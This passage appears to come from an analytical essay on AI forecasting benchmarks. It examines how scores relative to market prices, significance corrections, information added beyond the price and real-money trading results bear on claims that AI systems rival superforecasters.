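A negative score means the forecast did better than the market price. Anyone who submits that price, m, scores zero on every question. Dominus reports that FRI chose this adjustment so that forecasters would rank above the market only by outperforming it.

To get back to the usual scale, the board adds C, the average Brier score of the due-date price over all resolved market questions. A forecaster with an average adjusted score of d therefore gets an index of

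100 × (1 − √(d + C)).

On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. Setting d to zero gives the *price-copying score*, 72.3. The older freeze value's Brier score was 0.0076 worse, so a forecaster who submitted it would have scored 70.9.

| Forecaster | d | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price, unchanged | 0 | 72.3 |
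| Freeze value, unchanged | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Dominus treats 70.9 as the score for adding nothing to the market price, and 72.3 as a score that copying could not achieve, because no prompt contained the due-date price. This is right for a system limited to its prompt, but a tournament system with web access can look up the price on the due date, so 72.3 is the fairer standard for it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.9 and 239 scored no higher than 72.3.

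Both figures change over time because C depends on which questions have resolved. If several events surprise the market, C rises and every index falls. On 9 April the due-date price would have scored 76.3, so C was about 0.056. Over the next four months C rose by 37% and the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and d had not changed. Their lead over the due-date price also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3, because the same difference in Brier score changes the square root less when errors are larger.

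In a comparison that people have already quoted, Good Judgment reported in April that the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 80.3 and the nearest AI entrant 75.8, and calculated that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With the value of C from August, the same scores would make it 33% larger. The AI's 75.8 was also slightly below the score of the due-date price, which Good Judgment didn't mention, so the best AI system of the time was probably doing no better than someone who looked up the price.

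Dominus suggests that FRI draw the price-copying score as a line on the leaderboard and publish d next to the index. This would take very little work, since the scoring code already calculates the values needed.

### Testing 527 entries against the price

A score above the line could still be due to luck. Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, and randomly resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much d varied.

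On this test, 437 entries were clearly worse than the price. The only two that were clearly better were Cassi AI's system (95% interval for d from −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' median forecast (−0.0354 to −0.0016).

Two winners are about what chance would produce. A forecaster exactly as good as the price has a 2.5% chance of looking clearly better on a test like this. If the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse were all exactly as good as the price, the expected number of false winners would be 2.25.

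To allow for this, Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of all the findings it reports. It starts from each entry's *p-value*, the chance of doing at least this well by luck if the entry only matched the price. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with

0.05 × k/527.

The procedure then accepts every entry up to the last place where the p-value is within the limit for that place. No entry qualified, as even the smallest p-value, Cassi's 0.004, was above the first-place limit of 0.000095. The superforecasters had the second smallest, 0.017, against a limit of 0.00019, and the next entry had 0.035.

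After the correction, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price, five more than before. The correction added findings because its p-value limit rises with each place in the ranking, and by place 442 it is 0.042, looser than the original test's 0.025. This is reasonable because when most entries really are worse than the price, few of those that appear worse do so by chance.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve the uncorrected test, because FRI and Good Judgment had singled them out in public before the analysis. For the superforecasters this is reasonable. FRI picked them as the human standard in 2024, before anyone knew the outcomes, so 0.017 is moderately good evidence that they beat the price. (It would be weaker if some of their 57 questions depended on the same events, because the test treats them as independent.)

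The argument is much weaker for Cassi. FRI singled out Cassi's system in July because it ranked so high on market questions, and the August results used largely the same outcomes. If 90 independent entries had only matched the price, there would be a 30% chance that at least one reached a p-value of 0.004 or less by luck.

Subtracting the price's score could also favour forecasters who had harder questions. Dominus found that when the price's Brier score was higher on a question, the average forecaster's was higher by only two-thirds as much, so a typical entry does better relative to the market on questions where the market does badly. This doesn't explain the superforecasters' result, because adjusting for their mix of questions only changed d from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

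### Why subtracting the price doesn't reward independent thinking

When everyone answers the same questions, ranking forecasters by d gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the plain Brier score, so using d gives no extra advantage to forecasters who know something the market doesn't.

The proof takes one line. Let M be the price's average Brier score on those questions and B the forecaster's. Then

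d = B − M.

M is the same for every forecaster, so subtracting it from B to get d doesn't change how the forecasters rank.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. The two rankings were identical in every round. In the first, from July 2024, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, at 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 had received the price. A league table of "performance relative to the market" would therefore have ranked first the model that strayed least from the market price.

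Subtracting the market price's score from a forecaster's score helps adjust for difficulty when forecasters answer different questions, but it doesn't show whether a good forecast came from the market or from somewhere else. If evaluators estimate difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, subtracting the price's score first makes no difference, because the model's difficulty estimate for each question absorbs it.

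### Contribution beyond the price

A different calculation can pick up information that the price lacks. It fits two statistical models to the outcomes. One predicts each outcome from the market price alone, and the other from the price and the forecast together:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b ln(m/(1 − m)) + c ln(f/(1 − f)).

Here P is the predicted chance of Yes, m is the price and f is the forecast. The software fits a, b and c to the outcomes. The first model leaves out the last term. The forecast's *contribution beyond the price* is the second model's average logarithmic score over the questions minus the first's. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural.

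Imagine 100 questions that the market prices at 50% each. A forecaster gives 70% to half of them and 30% to the other half, and 35 of the first group and 15 of the second resolve Yes. With only the price, the first model can do no better than 50% every time, which scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. The second model can use the forecasts to tell the groups apart, and scores

0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611.

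The contribution is 0.082 nats. The next table shows what other forecasters would get on the same questions.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Brier score | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50%, the price | 0.250 | 0 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.210 | 0.082 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.273 | 0.082 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.370 | 0.082 |

The third forecaster is so overconfident that its Brier score is worse than the price's, but it separates the groups just as well as the second, and a smaller c in the model corrects the overconfidence. The last forecaster is reliably wrong, and a negative c gives the same benefit. Contribution therefore measures whether a forecast would be useful to someone who already has the price and knows how to adjust the forecast. Someone who wants to act on the forecast without adjusting it needs the Brier score, and Vaticinus Research recommends publishing both measures.

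The weight c is an unstable measure when a forecaster sees the price, because the forecast and the price are then so alike that shifting weight from one to the other has little effect on the model's predictions. Vaticinus Research found that c fell when a prompt included the price, while the contribution stayed close to zero and if anything rose slightly.

Contribution is too noisy to rank individual forecasters. When Vaticinus Research randomly split a round's questions in half and ranked the entries by contribution on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. Contribution can still be informative for a large group of forecasters.

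### What models and superforecasters added

Vaticinus Research applied this measure to 370,972 forecasts from rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. FRI had itself prompted the models that made them, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series. The average contribution was 0.0012 nats, compared with 0.091 nats for 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round.

A gain of 0.091 nats is what one would get from sorting coin flips into two groups that come up Yes 71% and 29% of the time. Sorting them into groups of 52.4% and 47.6% would gain 0.0012 nats. Newer models did no better than older ones, and the average contribution fell by 0.0012 nats for each later year of release.

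These figures include a correction, because adding a forecast to the statistical model always improves the fit a little, even if the forecast is random noise. With N questions, the expected improvement from noise is about 1/(2N), which is 0.002 nats for a forecasting model with 250 questions and 0.018 for a superforecaster with 28. Before the correction, the average improvements were 0.0046 and 0.109 nats.

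The models' figure looks reliable. Vaticinus Research also fitted the statistical models to half of the July 2024 questions and tested them on the other half, which avoids the problem, and got −0.001. The superforecasters had answered too few questions for this check, so their figure depends on an approximation that works best with large samples, and some of them had answered only 20 market questions. On the 56 questions that superforecasters had answered, the difference between them and the models was 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the advantage could be large or close to zero.

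The date of the price is a bigger worry. Vaticinus Research describes the price only as a "pre-fixed snapshot", but it was probably the older freeze value. Its Brier score was 0.131 on the 56 questions, while the due-date price scored 0.100 on the 57 questions in Dominus's analysis, which must be nearly the same set.

If so, the superforecasters had up to nine days of news that the price didn't reflect, and the measure would count that news as insight. Their median forecast beat the older price by 0.044 in Brier score but the due-date price by only 0.017. On that evidence, about 60% of their apparent advantage came from comparing them with an old price. Most of the models couldn't search for later news, so part of the gap between models and people may come from unequal access to news. FRI publishes the due-date price, so it would be easy to repeat the calculation with it.

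Systems that search did slightly better. Entries from outside teams, many of which use tools, averaged 0.0040 nats, but the average is almost zero without their best round. The near-zero result for models covers only questions with an active market. A forecaster can add more where nobody has set a good price.

The preprint hasn't been through peer review, and Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems itself. It has published its code, and the data are FRI's.

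### Equal to superforecasters, or better than the price?

The two human results bear on an argument that began in July 2026. On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Eight days later Good Judgment replied that the claim came "with huge asterisks".

FRI tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy. But these results don't show that the accuracies are equal, because with only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, the test could miss even a fairly large difference. FRI warned that the results might shift as more questions resolved.

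Good Judgment's main complaint was that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters in that exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment says that its own teams discuss and revise their forecasts, and it cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. According to its April article, about eight people on average forecast each ForecastBench question, while Good Judgment uses at least 16 for even its smallest commissions. So FRI may have tested superforecasters below their best.

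The age of the superforecasters' forecasts is a problem even if superforecasters haven't changed, because the tournament board compares them with market prices from 2024 and compares Cassi with later prices. This is fair if both sets of prices were equally hard to beat. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, Cassi's lead over the market is more impressive than the superforecasters' lead. It is less impressive if the newer questions come from quieter markets with less accurate prices. We can't tell from FRI's data which is the case, because the two sets of questions don't overlap.

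FRI's parity test also couldn't resolve Good Judgment's complaint about unexamined copying. A system that copied the due-date price would trail the superforecasters by 3.3 points on market questions. Because dataset and market scores count equally, it could still reach parity overall by beating them by 3.3 points on dataset questions, without adding anything to any market price.

Cassi's system scored 4.3 points higher than submitting the due-date market price would have, so unless it was lucky, it did more than copy the price. This comparison doesn't show that the 239 entries that scored no higher than copying would have added anything to the price.

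We would learn more from new human forecasts than from further analysis of the old ones. FRI doesn't appear to have published any results from its planned autumn 2026 round. Ideally, people and AI systems would answer the same questions on the same day, and FRI would compare both sets of forecasts with the market price at that moment. Having 228 resolved market questions, four times the present number, would halve the margin of error.

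Metaculus already runs a live comparison of bots with professional forecasters. Good Judgment pointed out in July that the professionals had led by a large margin in every quarterly contest. Wilson (2026) has since reported, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer of 2026. This contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts, but it too compares bots with people, and a bot can equal a good human forecaster without improving on a market price.

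### Trading against the market

Several benchmarks compare forecasts with the market by design. Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, measures each model's advantage over the market price and, as Vaticinus Research explains, gives less weight to questions that don't separate good forecasters from poor ones. This helps with near-certain questions, but a question can separate forecasters well even when the price already reflects everything the best forecasters know.

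In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues hide the market price from the model by removing search results that show it. They also leave out markets priced below 10% or above 90%. All the models they tested were less accurate than the market. In the cases where a model was furthest behind, public information it had missed explained nearly three times as much of the gap as information it had misread. ForecastGym also has a mode in which the model sees the prices and can buy, hold or close a position.

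In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, starting on 12 January 2026. The models could trade every 15 to 45 minutes, search the web and keep notes. By 9 March all six had lost money, from 16.0% for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

This design is attractive because copying the market price earns nothing. An agent that bets while agreeing with the price only pays trading costs, so it can profit only by being right where the market is wrong.

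In an ideal market, profit and contribution beyond the price are the same thing. Suppose a bettor knows that the true chances on the 100 questions priced at 50% are 70% and 30%, and stakes the share of the account that maximises long-run growth (the Kelly rule). The logarithm of the account then grows by an average of 0.082 per bet, which is exactly the contribution in nats and means the account grows by about 8.6% per bet.

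Real markets break this link in several ways. The buying price is higher than the selling price, often by two to five cents on a contract that pays a dollar. If a contract's midpoint is 50 cents and it costs 52 cents to buy, a trader who knows the true chance is 52.4% has an expected profit of 0.4 cents before fees. The average contribution that Vaticinus Research found for models would be almost worthless to a trader. Limits on bets also reduce growth. For a 70% chance priced at 50%, a trader following the Kelly rule would stake 40% of the account, but Prediction Arena allows only 15% on any one market, which cuts the growth from 0.082 to 0.049.

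An agent that trades often can lose a lot of money without making bad forecasts. If it buys at 50 cents and sells at 48, it loses 4%. Doing that seven times with its whole account would lose it a quarter of its money, even if its probabilities were as good as the market's. All six models finished with less than the $10,000 they started with, but they made between 129 and 886 trades each, so their losses don't reliably measure how badly they forecast.

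Luck and timing also affect returns. A version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February and down 20.0% a month later. The share of winning bets isn't much help either, because the win rate needed to make a profit depends on the price paid. A bet that costs 90 cents has to win more than 90% of the time, while one that costs five cents has to win only slightly more than 5% of the time. When the same models traded on Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets and lost 1.9% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost only 0.1%.

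Some AI traders have done far better. Hindustan Times reports that a developer of the forecasting system Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is almost 16 doublings, which is hard to attribute to one or two lucky bets. However, nobody knows how many people tried something similar and lost their money.

Making money on Kalshi still doesn't make Preseen the best forecaster. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the developer says he couldn't do it again, because there is only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI has already taken it. The article suggests that AI traders profit mainly from speed and diligence, since they can look for mispriced contracts in hundreds of markets a week. A good human forecaster might need hours to find and analyse one, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. Preseen's bot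 fell to around 40th place partway through Metaculus's summer tournament and finished outside the top five.

A trading benchmark could separate forecasting from trading by asking the agent for a probability every time it looks at a market, whether or not it bets, and recording the current buying and selling prices with each answer. Evaluators could then calculate the Brier score, how much the forecast adds to the price, and the profit from the same run. This would take little extra work, because the agent already reads the prices. Evaluators should keep only a few forecasts per market, because two answers given half an hour apart are nearly the same forecast.
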